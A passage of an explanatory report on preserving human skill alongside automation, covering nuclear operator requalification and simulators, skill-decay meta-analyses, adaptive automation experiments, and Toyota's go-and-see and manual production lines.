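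If the pressure keeps dropping, the crew must eventually stop the main coolant pumps. Left running, the pumps would drive more water out through the leak, and if they later failed, there might not be enough water left to cover the core. Staff at the Comanche Peak plant (CPNPP) in Texas used this example when they commented on a draft of the NRC's examination standards, which required each test of a single task to contain at least two critical steps. They objected that some important tasks have only one, which in this case is stopping the pumps.

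Examiners concentrate on *critical tasks* like this one. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021) cover initial licensing examinations and the requalification examinations that the NRC conducts itself. They require examiners to define in advance what would count as failure. An instruction to start a pump "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch" is not enough, because an operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still satisfy it. Examiners must therefore also set a lower limit.

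Examiners count lesser errors too, and record a significant deficiency if, for example, a candidate's poor response leads to an automatic shutdown that the right response would have avoided. They also assess how well candidates diagnose problems, follow procedures and communicate, and how well senior operators direct the crew.

In the debriefing, the instructors and the crew review what the crew noticed, decided and missed. If the exercise was part of the annual test and an operator failed, the NRC may require the operator to complete more training, and provide evidence of it, before returning to licensed duties. Plants must also provide an accelerated programme for anyone whose evaluations clearly show the need. An operator who has not passed the required tests cannot renew the licence, which lasts six years.

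### How closely the simulator must match the plant

A simulator used to practise routine operations must reproduce the plant's general behaviour and have a similar layout of instruments and controls. When instructors use it to evaluate a crew's response to an emergency, it must reproduce the plant's behaviour accurately, and its layout must "closely parallel" the real one. The plant may also evaluate the crew at its actual control panel, where crew members describe what they would do without operating the controls.

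A plant usually trains its crews on a copy of its own control room, driven by a computer model of its reactor. Section 55.46 of the rules requires the plant to test the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies. The technical details come from an industry standard. In April 2026 the NRC proposed to endorse the 2018 edition, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* (2026).

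Training on a simulator that closely matches the control room lets an operator reach for the right switch without searching, but, as Bainbridge pointed out, a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

### How fast unused skills fade

Research on skill decay can help show whether a year or two is a sensible interval between drills. Few of these studies involve reactor crews, and most measure how well people carry out a task they have learned.

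Arthur and colleagues (1998) reviewed skill decay by pooling 189 results from 53 articles. People tested within a day of training had lost almost nothing, but after more than a year without practice the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations. At that point, a typical person does worse than about 92% of trainees did when training ended. People retained physical skills better than mental ones, speed better than accuracy, and skill at realistic tasks better than skill at artificial laboratory ones.

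Much of the older research tested people after only days or weeks, according to Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a dissertation that brought in newer studies covering months and years, many of them from medicine. The version published in a psychology journal, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports and estimates a rate of loss:

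| What the test measured | Extra loss per month without practice | Time to lose half of what training had added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 standard deviations | about 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.06 standard deviations | about 13 months |
| A mixture of the two | 0.06 standard deviations | about 11 months |

On these figures, three months away from a task adds about a quarter of a standard deviation to the loss of accuracy. This modest increase suggests that a quarterly minimum is frequent enough for tasks that come up on an ordinary shift. A two-year gap looks much too long for a fault that people meet only in drills. Tatel cites a study by de Ruijter and colleagues (2014) in which only 5% of medical students passed a first-aid and basic life-support test two years after they had qualified.

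Reactor operators probably lose their skills more slowly than those students, because they repeat the cycle throughout their careers. Faults also overlap, so a crew that rehearses one kind of leak practises many of the procedures it would use for another. *Procedural skill retention and decay* lists occasional chances to perform a task, along with the task's type and complexity, among the factors that may affect the rate of loss.

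Another review, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, gives less support for any particular interval. It covers only research relevant to training at work, with 111 results from 35 manuscripts. The average loss was 0.38 standard deviations. It was very small within a day (0.08) and ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 over longer periods, but did not rise steadily with time. This review is closer to the NRC's situation but much smaller, so differences between jobs could hide a real trend. The evidence supports regular refreshers, but it cannot show that 24 months is better than 18 or 30.

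The estimates in the table apply only to skills with a physical component, because Tatel excluded tasks in which people only recite a procedure or recognise the right answer. They would cover starting the correct pump, but might not cover working out that the plant needs it. If mental skills fade faster, as Arthur and colleagues found, a crew may need to practise diagnosing faults more often than working the controls. Casner's 747 pilots similarly retained their steering skills better than their navigating skills.

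### Faults that crews have not rehearsed

Drills would be much less useful if crews learned only to recognise the faults their instructors use in them. Two sets of experiments with licensed crews offer some evidence on whether crews learn more than that. Both measured how well crews diagnosed and handled emergencies, but neither compared them with crews that had not done drills.

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis watched crews at two plants deal with difficult simulated emergencies for *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994). Up to eleven crews from each plant took part in each of two emergencies, for a total of 38 cases. One emergency was a leak from the high-pressure reactor system into a connected system built for lower pressure. The other was a loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor.

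Nuclear crews follow very detailed emergency procedures, but they sometimes still need to understand what is happening. Roth and colleagues found a number of cases that the procedures did not fully cover, where crew members coped by forming their own explanation of events and planning ahead. It is encouraging that trained crews can do more than repeat rehearsed steps, but we can't tell from the study whether they learned to do so in drills, from years of running the plant, or in some other way.

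In the second set of experiments, at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, researchers observed real crews to check several methods of predicting how often operators make mistakes. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang, Forester and colleagues, 2009) describes how fourteen crews faced two versions of the same accident. A tube had burst in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to make steam. Each crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it.

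In the simpler version, the crews saw the signs they knew from training, including a radiation alarm on the steam side. All but one crew isolated the generator within the 20 minutes allowed. In the harder version, a steam pipe broke first, and the usual radiation readings did not appear. The crews had 25 minutes, but seven of the fourteen took longer.

A later report by Bye, Lois, Dang and colleagues (2011) describes another problem for the same crews. Towards the end of the harder version, a relief valve failed to close fully after the crew had used it to lower the pressure. For seven crews the indicator correctly showed the valve was open, and all seven dealt with it in time. For the other seven it wrongly showed the valve was closed, and none of them did. The time limit of only a few minutes made this a severe test, but a similar fault misled operators in the 1979 accident at Three Mile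 Island in Pennsylvania, which led to much of today's simulator training. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the panel suggested it had closed, and more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak.

Success on rehearsed faults therefore only partly carries over to unfamiliar ones. All of these crews knew how to respond to burst tubes and leaking valves, but they had trouble when the usual sign was missing or false. Some of the difference arises because the harder version is harder for anyone, however well trained. The crews also used computer screens that differed from the panels in their own control rooms, which may have slowed them. Even so, the results fit those for the 747 pilots, who did not seem to benefit from refresher training in puzzling instrument readings.

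Bainbridge advises teaching general strategies for unknown faults. Instructors could use this advice to improve drills inexpensively by removing or falsifying the most obvious symptom of a familiar accident, so that the crew has to reason from the remaining instruments. The rules allow this, since the standard list already includes failed instruments and malfunctioning automatic controls. Crews would probably fail more often, which is a reason to use such scenarios in training first and to be careful about including them in a test that can take an operator off shift.

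### The cost, and the effect of binding every plant

The largest cost is probably staff time. A reactor needs a crew around the clock, or 168 hours a week, which takes just over four crews working 40 hours each. If each crew also spends one week in six on training, the plant needs just over five, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Replacing licensed operators is slow. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes ten candidates for senior operator licences at the Vogtle plant in Georgia who began preparing nearly two years before their examinations in spring 2011. They were preparing for a first licence, but the time this takes gives a plant a strong reason to keep its existing licence holders qualified.

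The simulator is expensive too. A company cannot easily share one between plants with different control rooms, and it needs instructors to run the exercises and engineers to update the model whenever the plant changes. Operator licensing also involves paperwork. The NRC estimates that its licensing rules require 171,299 hours of reporting and record-keeping a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear License Paperwork*. That averages about 1,800 hours for each of the 94 respondents, or most of a full-time job. Requalification accounts for only part of this, since the figure covers all the paperwork for operator licences.

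A company that took on these costs voluntarily could be at a disadvantage, because its electricity would cost more to produce than its competitors' and the benefit would come only if a serious fault occurred, which might take decades or never happen. A rule that binds every plant removes this disadvantage. It also protects training inside the company, since a manager who is short of staff cannot cancel the annual test to get through a busy month. Airlines have no similar rule to protect hand flying on passenger flights.

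The licence also makes competitors less likely to hire away operators the plant has trained, because it is valid only at the plant named on it and expires when the holder leaves the company. An experienced operator who moves brings a good deal of general knowledge, but the new employer must still pay for training on its own plant and repeat the licensing process. Becker's argument that firms cannot recoup the cost of general training therefore applies less to operators than to, say, programmers.

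The rule protects a plant only against competitors that must also follow it, but nuclear plants compete with gas, wind and solar power, whose operators do not need an NRC licence. These competitors avoid the cost of the required crews and simulators, which gives them an advantage and gives the nuclear industry a reason to press for lighter requirements. A uniform minimum can also discourage a plant from exceeding it, since its rivals would not share the cost of extra practice.

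## Automation that hands tasks back to people

Airline pilots fly by hand when the captain allows it, and reactor supervisors return to the control room because a rule requires it. With adaptive automation, designers build the rules for when a person takes over a task into the machine. The machine may return a task for only a few minutes, so people could in principle stay in contact with the work all day without leaving their posts for a simulator.

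Most of the evidence comes from simulations that lasted minutes or hours. Experimenters measured how well people watched an automatic system, spotted targets or coped with a heavy workload. They did not test whether handing tasks back to people for years would improve their strategic judgement.

Designers of these systems usually want to even out the workload, and practice is a side benefit. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping people's workload within a "proper" range, since too little work can be as harmful as too much. A system built this way gives tasks back to people in quiet periods and takes them away in busy ones, so people practice mostly on easy cases.

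### What prompts a handover

Researchers call whatever prompts a handover the *trigger*. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) sort triggers by their source, which may be the person, the system, its surroundings, the task, or the time and place.

The simplest trigger for handing a task back is a fixed schedule, such as ten minutes of manual work every two hours. It needs no sensors and people can prepare for it, but the task may come back at a bad moment, so O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the NRC, do not count fixed schedules as adaptive automation. A schedule is still attractive for maintaining skill because everybody gets the practice, including people who seem to be doing fine.

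A system can also adjust how much it automates according to a person's measured performance. In an experiment described by O'Hara and Higgins, Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011) had people supervise several simulated drones and combined their results on various tasks into one score. The automation did more when the score fell below one threshold and less when it rose above another. People analysed images better this way than with fixed automation. But this approach gives the least practice to whoever performs worst. To preserve skill or attention, a designer may need to do the opposite and return a task to someone who has been monitoring it badly.

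Workload is a third possible trigger. A computer can estimate it by counting the targets on a screen, by checking when the person neglects a secondary task, or by measuring physiological signals such as brain waves, heart rate and eye movements. Sebok and colleagues (2003) recorded students' brain waves during a tracking task and provided automatic help when the signals indicated a rising workload. These students tracked better than others who got help at the same times regardless of their own workload, so the timing of the help seems to matter as well as the amount. In a control room, though, talking, moving about or strong emotion could distort the signals.

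Finally, people can ask for tasks back themselves, which most prefer. In Kidwell and colleagues (2012), students supervising several autonomous vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they requested changes in automation than when their scores triggered the changes, although their workload was higher. But requests are a poor safeguard against complacency, because someone who has stopped checking a system has little reason to ask for the task back. People who feel rusty may also avoid the task, like the pilots who switched on the autopilot as soon as they could in a graded test.

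The designer of any automatic trigger must decide how far a measurement has to move before the task switches between person and machine. If a person's score hovers around the threshold, control could pass back and forth every few seconds. Taylor and colleagues (2013) suggest a slight delay so that the system can check whether the change lasts.

### Ten minutes in charge of the engines

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) is the best-known test of whether returning a task to people makes them more alert. Participants, who were not professional pilots, flew a simulation in three 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while watching for failures in the automatic system that handled the engines.

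All groups were poor at detecting failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. In the middle of the second session, the experimenters handed the engine task to everyone in one group for ten minutes, then returned it to the automation. In another group, they handed it only to people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. For the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

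Once the automation was back on, both groups that had used manual control detected significantly more failures. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. This is a large gain, but from a low starting point. Someone who had been catching three failures in ten would still miss about half after a 66% improvement.

The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the ten minutes of manual control. The benefit appeared within that time, but the experiment cannot show whether any of it would have lasted until the next day.

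Some of the improvement among the poor monitors may have been chance, since people picked for an unusually bad score tend to do better next time anyway. That tendency cannot explain the gain in the group where everybody took the task back. Together, the two results suggest that a system could get much of the benefit while interrupting only the people who need it.

The cause of the benefit is less clear. The control groups continued without interruption, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of doing the engine task from the effect of any interruption that drew attention to it. A warning that the automation had been failing might have worked as well, and would have taken less effort. The study also measured only whether people noticed a failure, not whether they could diagnose it, which Casner's 747 pilots had found harder.

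### A model of complacency

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, tried to explain such findings with a computer model. A connectionist model is a network of simple linked units that learns from experience by strengthening some links and weakening others. Theirs reproduces the decline in monitoring under automation and the effect of returning control to the operator from time to time. It also accounts for the effects of task complexity and of changes in the automation's reliability.

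If complacency is learned, motivation alone will not prevent it. With each uneventful minute, a person learns that they don't need to respond to the display. A period of manual control gives them a reason to connect what they see with what they should do. O'Hara and Higgins cite Farrell and Lewandowsky for the related suggestion that intermittent returns to manual control may help operators learn and remember how the automation behaves.

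On this view, the benefit should wear off as uneventful minutes accumulate again, which favours returning the task repeatedly over one long session. The right length would depend on how quickly people relearn the task compared with how quickly they become complacent, and both speeds probably differ from job to job. Parasuraman and colleagues tried a single ten-minute spell, so their results cannot show whether five minutes would have been enough or when people would have needed another spell. A designer would have to test several lengths and intervals on the actual task.

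### Scheduled shifts and help with decisions

Kaber and Endsley tested scheduled shifts between low, intermediate and high levels of automation on a more demanding task. Students tracked and eliminated moving targets while doing a separate monitoring task. According to O'Hara and Higgins, how well the students handled the targets depended mainly on the level of automation, and they did best when it was low.

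Intermediate automation gave the students better *situation awareness*, the knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Researchers often test this by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking people about what they had been watching. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) reports that shifts in control mainly affected workload and the monitoring task, which students did better when control shifted. Changing who was in control also improved monitoring in the 1996 experiment.

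Two other experiments come a little closer to testing judgement. McGarry and colleagues (2005) had participants in a simulated battle identify the most dangerous enemy units and decide which friendly unit should engage them. The automation helped with information in some periods and with the decision itself in others. Participants made more accurate decisions with the decision aid if they had previously worked with only the information aid. This suggests that making the choice themselves first helped them use an imperfect aid later. But the experimenters set the goal, and participants chose only how to pursue it.

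Ryser (2003) trained novice operators on a simulated methanol plant. Those who worked with different levels of automation in different trials understood the automation's role better than those who trained mainly by hand or mainly with high automation. The level never changed during a trial, so the result supports varied training more than handovers in the middle of a job. It may still be relevant to managers, because anyone who delegates to a machine needs to know what it does and does not do.

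Hilburn tested the idea in air traffic control because most earlier evidence that it improved monitoring and preserved manual skill came from simpler control and monitoring tasks. One measure of mental effort was pupil width, which increases when people think hard. In heavy traffic, it was about the same whether controllers always worked by hand or always had automation, perhaps because their pupils could not widen much further. Overall, the physiological data suggested that shifting tasks between person and computer could keep mental workload under control. These data measure effort, and a controller with a comfortable workload may still make poor decisions.

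Adaptive automation has a less certain record when it helps with decisions. In a simplified air traffic simulation by Kaber and colleagues (2005), it worked better when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. *Adaptive automation based on air traffic controller decision making* describes a system that rates the quality of controllers' decisions and intervenes before the controllers become overloaded. The system improved safety and efficiency compared with manual control.

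A related experiment, *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, found that more support of this kind made participants more frustrated and less willing to accept it, and did not improve their workload ratings. The paper recommends that the computer help combine information but leave every decision to the controller. This would also suit people who set goals, because they would get the facts about execution without a machine correcting their choices. None of these air traffic studies tested whether the controllers became better at deciding.

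### What the reviews found

O'Hara and Higgins describe about 26 experiments in which people worked with changing levels of automation. They conclude that adaptive automation generally improves task performance, although performance did not improve in some experiments. The results for workload and situation awareness were mixed.

Several of these experiments compared adaptive automation only with fully manual work, so any help from a computer might have produced the same improvement. A 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and others was a better test. Students supervised unmanned vehicles and had to notice when a target had moved. They noticed more changes and reported a lower workload when automation came on only after their detection fell below a set level than when it was on all the time. Situation awareness did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

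O'Hara and Higgins found only one specific test of whether the approach helps people detect automation failures, the 1996 experiment, and they call the support "quite limited". Most of the participants in the studies they reviewed were students with little training, working on simplified desktop versions of real systems. Professional operators approach decisions differently and work in crews. Students might gain more than professionals from a short period of manual control because they are still learning the task, or less because they have no old skill to revive.

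A more recent review by Johnson pooled 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. Its averages, in standard deviations, all favour adaptive automation:

| Outcome | Average advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot check which experiments produced the averages. The comparison was sometimes with fixed automation and sometimes with manual control. Few experiments could measure accidents, so "safety" mostly means laboratory substitutes such as situation awareness. Some studies found no difference in performance, typically when the workload was low or the fixed automation already did the job well.

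Johnson reports that gains were largest when systems responded to the person's state, and smallest and least consistent when they responded to the person's performance. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, people sometimes felt more loaded, tired and anxious when their performance triggered the change than when an event or their own choice did. They may feel that the system is correcting them, or worry that it will take over as soon as they falter.

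There is very little evidence on whether people keep their skills. None of Johnson's 35 studies measured long-term skill retention, and only two had participants do the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference between people who had used adaptive and fixed automation. The other found slightly worse manual performance after adaptive automation because the system had been handling the critical parts, which is the risk with a trigger that removes work whenever it gets difficult.

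Designers could avoid handovers by always leaving part of the task with the person. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008) had students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with different levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer diagnosed faults and repaired them once the student approved. At the level below, it diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, but students had to carry them out. After the automation failed, there was some evidence that students who had used the highest level had lost skill in controlling the system. Manzey and colleagues therefore preferred medium levels of automation when people must keep their manual skills.

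In a pooled analysis of 18 studies (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014), more automation improved results while it worked but made them worse when it failed. An organisation that needs people as a fallback may do better to automate somewhat less at all times than to automate nearly everything and hand the work back to people at intervals. Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements over months of real work.

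### What each handover costs

People often do worse just after a task switches between manual and automatic control. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) had students play Tetris, a video game in which players rotate falling blocks to fit them together. In automatic mode, the computer showed where the block would land. Switching in either direction disrupted the students' mental rotation of the blocks. At the hardest setting, students did better after switching to automatic than after switching to manual, and at the easiest setting they did better after switching to manual. The switches followed a timetable and may have come at awkward moments, but the pattern suggests that a system should return tasks to people when the work is easy.

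Experiments with simulated ground robots also show that a person's workload matters. Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) varied the number of targets students had to handle. When the number fell, students with adaptive automation detected threats better than those with fixed automation or none. When the number rose, adaptive automation still did better than fixed automation but had no clear advantage over manual work. The type of automation did not affect how well students noticed changes on a map. In a follow-up, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that switching harmed performance under a high workload, probably because it distracted people who were already busy.

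The most dangerous drawback of handing tasks back may be surprise about who is in control. Research on aircraft and other systems with several automatic modes shows that operators often don't notice when the mode changes. After an unexpected return, the person and the computer may each wait for the other to act. Li and colleagues (2013) found a milder version of this problem when students steered a simulated robot arm. The students preferred to request changes themselves, partly because changes triggered by their performance sometimes confused them. Results were generally best when both kinds of trigger were available and students could override the system's changes.

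Johnson recommends that the display always show who is in control and why the system made a change, and that people be able to override it quickly. These measures should reduce surprise, but a notice also interrupts people, and an override lets them skip the practice. Announcing when a task will be handed back would avoid some of these problems, but it would also warn people to start paying attention, so their performance on the task would not show how closely they had been watching beforehand.

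If complacency builds up steadily, handing a task back to people often for short periods should keep them more alert, but each switch is another chance for confusion. The benefit probably outweighs the risk in slow processes, where a lapse of a few seconds does little harm. Handing back an aircraft's controls close to the ground would be much riskier.

### In control rooms

Nuclear designers have so far preferred to let operators choose when the level of automation changes. O'Hara and Higgins found few adaptive systems in the industry, and in those they found, operators command the changes. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a control system with a manual mode, an automatic mode, and a mode in which the operator acts with advice from the computer. The system also switches to manual after an abnormal event such as an emergency shutdown. That switch gives the crew no practice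 beforehand, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

When O'Hara and Higgins visited the American reactor company NuScale Power in 2016, it had planned for operators to periodically do some normally automatic tasks by hand so that they would not lose their skills. It also divided the automatic start-up of its reactor into stages, and operators would check the result of each stage before starting the next. Such checkpoints keep people informed without making them do the work, but approval fatigue could undermine them.

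Research in air traffic control is still at an earlier stage. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026), Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues were working out what an adaptive system would need to do and how it should explain its actions to controllers.

The French utility Électricité de France came closest to designing for people who set goals. It built a prototype control room called FITNESS, in which operators could choose how far to automate each procedure and carry out individual steps by hand. Its displays showed the plant's goals at the top and more detailed levels below for running equipment and finding faults. Pirus, who described the design, wanted to "entrust the operator with management of the goals" and to automate tasks in which operators had no proven advantage.

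An operator could have moved between directing the plant and working its equipment during one shift. Researchers could have used the prototype to test whether working at the detailed levels changed the goals operators chose, but O'Hara and Higgins found no published evaluation of it.

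## Toyota: going to see, and making parts by hand

The pilots and reactor crews described so far operate their equipment themselves. Toyota's go-and-see rule also applies to people further from the work, such as engineers who decide what a new car should offer and managers who decide how a factory should build it. Since about 2011, Toyota has also had some workers in Japan make parts by hand that machines could make, so they learn how to improve the machines.

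The evidence for both practices is much thinner than for hand flying or simulator drills. It consists mostly of Toyota's own figures, interviews and single cases, and none of it includes a test of skill or judgement.

### What a manager does on site

Mitsuru Kawai, then an executive vice president of Toyota, summarised the rule in a 2018 slide presentation, *Monozukuri Supporting Toyota’s Competitiveness* (*monozukuri* means "making things"). Decision-makers go to the source of a problem and check the facts themselves to find the true cause, then quickly reach agreement and act.

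Going to see differs from a tour, where visitors see what the host has chosen to show them and need not decide anything afterwards. *Lessons from Toyota*, a post on the management blog Right Attitudes, retells a company story that illustrates the difference. In the mid-1970s Shoichiro Toyoda, a member of the founding family and later chairman, visited a dealer who complained that an automatic transmission had failed, which hardly ever happened. Toyoda questioned the technician, rolled up a sleeve, reached into the drained oil and pulled out some metal filings. He took them back to Japan to test whether they had come from a broken part or were left over from machining. The story may have been embellished, but it shows Toyoda looking for evidence that could decide between two explanations.

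What visitors learn also depends on their attitude. Mitsuo Takano, a Toyota materials specialist, sometimes visits suppliers' factories to find out why a part broke. In *#23 Mitsuo Takano, the Master Materials Researcher Committed to the Fundamentals* (2026), an interview on Toyota's news site, Toyota Times, he warns that people who arrive as inspectors will not see what is really happening. He asks to study the supplier's workplace and treats the fault as a shared problem.

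Go-and-see can extend to doing the work oneself. In the early 1990s Takano was teaching apprentices about materials when Kawai, then an assistant manager in the forging division, asked him how he could teach without ever having forged anything. Takano ended up working at the forge with his students. Go-and-see usually starts from a particular problem or decision, whereas management by walking around, which researchers have tested in a randomised hospital trial, relies on regular rounds.

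The argument against relying on reports is that they take a problem out of its context. Right Attitudes calls any report an abstraction, and calls a solution that head office bases on one doubly abstracted. Whoever writes a report has to choose which details to include, often before anyone knows the problem's cause, and may leave out the one that matters. Toyoda's dealer might have reported a failed transmission without mentioning the filings.

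A report may also fail to convey how serious a problem is. The blog describes how engineers at Medtronic, a medical equipment company, had told its chief executive, Bill George, that their catheter was first-rate. George then watched it fall apart in a surgeon's hands during an operation. He later said that people have "no emotional association" with field reports.

### Driving across North America

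Go-and-see changed a goal in Toyota's redesign of the Sienna minivan for 2004. The chief engineer, Yuji Yokoya, had never designed a vehicle specifically for North America. He drove 53,000 miles across the continent in the outgoing Sienna, prototypes of the new one and competitors' minivans. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, many of the improvements came from this trip rather than from focus groups.

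Yokoya learned some ways to reach goals that any designer would have. On a bridge over the Mississippi at Memphis, the wind blew the van into the next lane, so he narrowed the gaps between body panels and added shields under the wheel wells. On the Alaska Highway, road noise stopped the driver from talking to passengers in the back, so he stiffened the underside and added sound-damping material.

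The blog Just A Car Guy (2017) recounts that the crowded streets of Santa Fe convinced him the van needed a tighter turning circle. Other observations led him to prioritize an all-wheel-drive option and ask for more interior room and more flexible cargo space.

Yokoya was finding out how customers used the van, not how workers built it, so his trip is weak evidence about whether contact with execution helps someone who sets goals. But it does qualify the idea that people's ability to decide what they want needs no protection, since a designer choosing for strangers in another country first has to find out what they need.

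It is harder to say whether the trip produced a better van than ordinary market research would have. Toyota hoped to sell 130,000 to 150,000 Siennas a year, up from about 81,000 in 2002. Reaching that target would not have shown that the trip worked better than market research, since the whole vehicle was new, and a focus group of parents might also have asked for more space.

### Three months for a three-week problem

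Toyota also trains people to investigate problems at length for themselves. Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's production system, set up the company's Operations Management Consulting Division in 1970. Toyota's plants and suppliers now use the division's principles to reduce waste and train employees.

In a 2014 Bloomberg report carried in the NZ Herald, Jeffrey Liker, who has written eight books about Toyota, described the training. A newcomer might get three months to complete a project at a supplier's loading docks. The newcomer's direct boss could have done it in three weeks, and the next manager up in about three days, but neither would give the answer. Akio Toyoda, the founder's grandson, went through this training early in his career and became Toyota's president in 2009.

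The method fits Bainbridge's point about learning through use. It also meets her condition for supervisors, because the newcomer's superiors could still solve the problem themselves and so can judge the newcomer's progress.

This approach takes about ten weeks longer than letting the direct boss do the job. That delay may be acceptable at a loading dock, but would not be for a dangerous fault. There is also no comparison with trainees who were given the answer in the first week. Toyoda told Liker that the company had lost the time to struggle while it was growing so fast. But he had reached the top of a company that his family founded, so his career is poor evidence that the training works.

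### Making crankshafts by hand

Toyoda asked Kawai to recreate the consulting division's atmosphere in the factories. According to Toyota UK's *TNGA explained*, Kawai joined Toyota in 1963, worked in the forging shop, and in 2015 became the first of its blue-collar workers to reach the highest level of management. The Japan Times (2018) reported that he still went to the forging plant every day instead of his executive office, and taught younger workers there.

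Kawai worried that as automation became more reliable, and defects and stoppages rarer, workers had fewer chances to develop the skills to improve quality or solve malfunctions (Toyota Times, *Nurturing People to Take on Challenges*, 2024). Bainbridge made a similar argument about process operators. Kawai had also seen Toyota engineers at plants in developing countries, where much of the work was still manual. He told Toyota UK that without manual skills of their own, they could offer only verbal advice, "like a pundit".

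By 2014 Toyota had introduced about 100 workspaces for manual work across its Japanese factories, Bloomberg reported. In one, at the Honsha plant, workers hammered and twisted hot metal into crankshafts, which turn the up-and-down motion of an engine's pistons into rotation. Machines normally make these parts. Bloomberg reported that lessons from the manual work had helped shorten the production line by 96% in three years, and that Toyota had cut the material wasted in making crankshafts by about 10%. Kawai said that manual work had also improved the production of axle beams and reduced the cost of chassis parts.

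These were small areas inside highly automated factories. The Motomachi plant used 760 robots in 96% of its production process. Kawai wanted to keep the robots, but said that people needed knowledge and skill "to teach the machine".

According to his 2018 slides, workers should first establish the whole process by hand, until they can do it safely. They should then gradually improve it and develop a craftsman's skill before transferring the result to simple, cheap machines that rarely produce defects. In one example, workers taught a painting robot the movements of someone skilled at spraying by hand. The robot then made smaller turns at the ends and painted the ends at the same time as the main surface.

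Henrik Bork describes a fuller example in a magazine from the consultancy Roland Berger. Kawai noticed that robots were making wide and sometimes defective welds on the base of the Land Cruiser, so he shut down the robot line and had people do the welding. They could see that the gap between the pieces was one millimetre in some places and half a millimetre in others, and adjust to it. Welding wire use fell by 10%. The workers then programmed the robots themselves, and one person could handle quality control instead of the three who had been needed to redo faulty welds.

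The welders learned something the robots' programmers had apparently missed, and used it to reprogram the robots. In doing so, they set goals on a small scale, because they decided what a good weld required and left the welding to the machine. The example does not show whether manual work also helps managers choose larger goals, such as how many cars to build or how quickly to develop them.

### The manual lines in 2025

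Toyota still had manual lines in the mid-2020s, although it has not said how many of the original 100 or so workspaces remain. Toyota Times' *The Kamigo Plant's Efforts to Connect History to the Next Generation* (2025) describes one at an engine plant. The line opened in 2013 to provide suitable work for employees rehired after retirement, and later was also used to train expert technicians. The plant's general manager said that people who assemble parts there go on to create automated machines that largely follow the order of the manual work. Toyota also uses some of the manual line's simple devices, which work by gravity or levers, on the plant's main production line.

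In late 2024, the chassis division at the Honsha plant was keeping some manual welding to train staff. A manager there said the division had once tested its latest welding machines against skilled technicians, and the technicians clearly outperformed them. Toyota Times reported that the forging division also deliberately kept some processes in which people work the steel by eye and hand. Its experts judge the metal's temperature by sight and the pressure by sound.

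According to a 2023 company presentation, Toyota was also using digital tools to preserve these skills. At its Teiho plant, it was analysing craftspeople's movements digitally to produce training tools, and it was looking into automating the skills later. If that succeeds, the company may need fewer people to learn each craft, but someone will still have to judge whether the recorded version is any good.

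### What Toyota's figures can support

Toyota itself reported the results for the crankshaft line, and Kawai, who promoted the manual work, directly supervised that area. Bloomberg gave no output figures for the shorter line, so it may have made fewer crankshafts than the old one. A 96% reduction in length also suggests that engineers redesigned the process, which they might have done without the manual work.

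Toyota was making other major changes at the same time. It was moving to shared manufacturing platforms that could cut costs by 30%, and it had stopped announcing new assembly plants, which may have left engineers more time to improve the existing ones. There was no comparison group of similar lines without manual work. The published examples are also successes, and a workspace where workers learned nothing useful would probably not have been reported.

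Toyota had about 100 workspaces, so it could have run a fair test by introducing them at some plants a year or two before others and comparing the waste. It could also have tested whether workers from the manual lines diagnosed machine faults faster than their colleagues. The figures it gave to the press measure line length and scrap, so they don't directly measure what the workers learned.

The welding example is more convincing because it includes what the workers noticed and how they used it. But a good engineer with a camera might have found the uneven gaps without stopping the line.

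### The unintended-acceleration recalls

Starting in 2009, Toyota recalled over 10 million vehicles because of unintended acceleration, in which a car speeds up without the driver intending it. Floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and some pedals were slow to return when released. NASA and the US road safety regulator found no electronic fault that could have caused the problem. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay US$1.2 billion to end an investigation by the US Justice Department, which said the company had covered up information and misled the public.

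Akio Toyoda told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Akio Toyoda* (2010) that Toyota had grown faster than it could develop its people. A division in Japan had made recall decisions without the customers' perspective. "One cannot rely on reports or data in a meeting room," he said, so part of his remedy was more go-and-see. Managers would drive the cars to check problems themselves, as Toyoda, a trained test driver, had already done with the recalled models.

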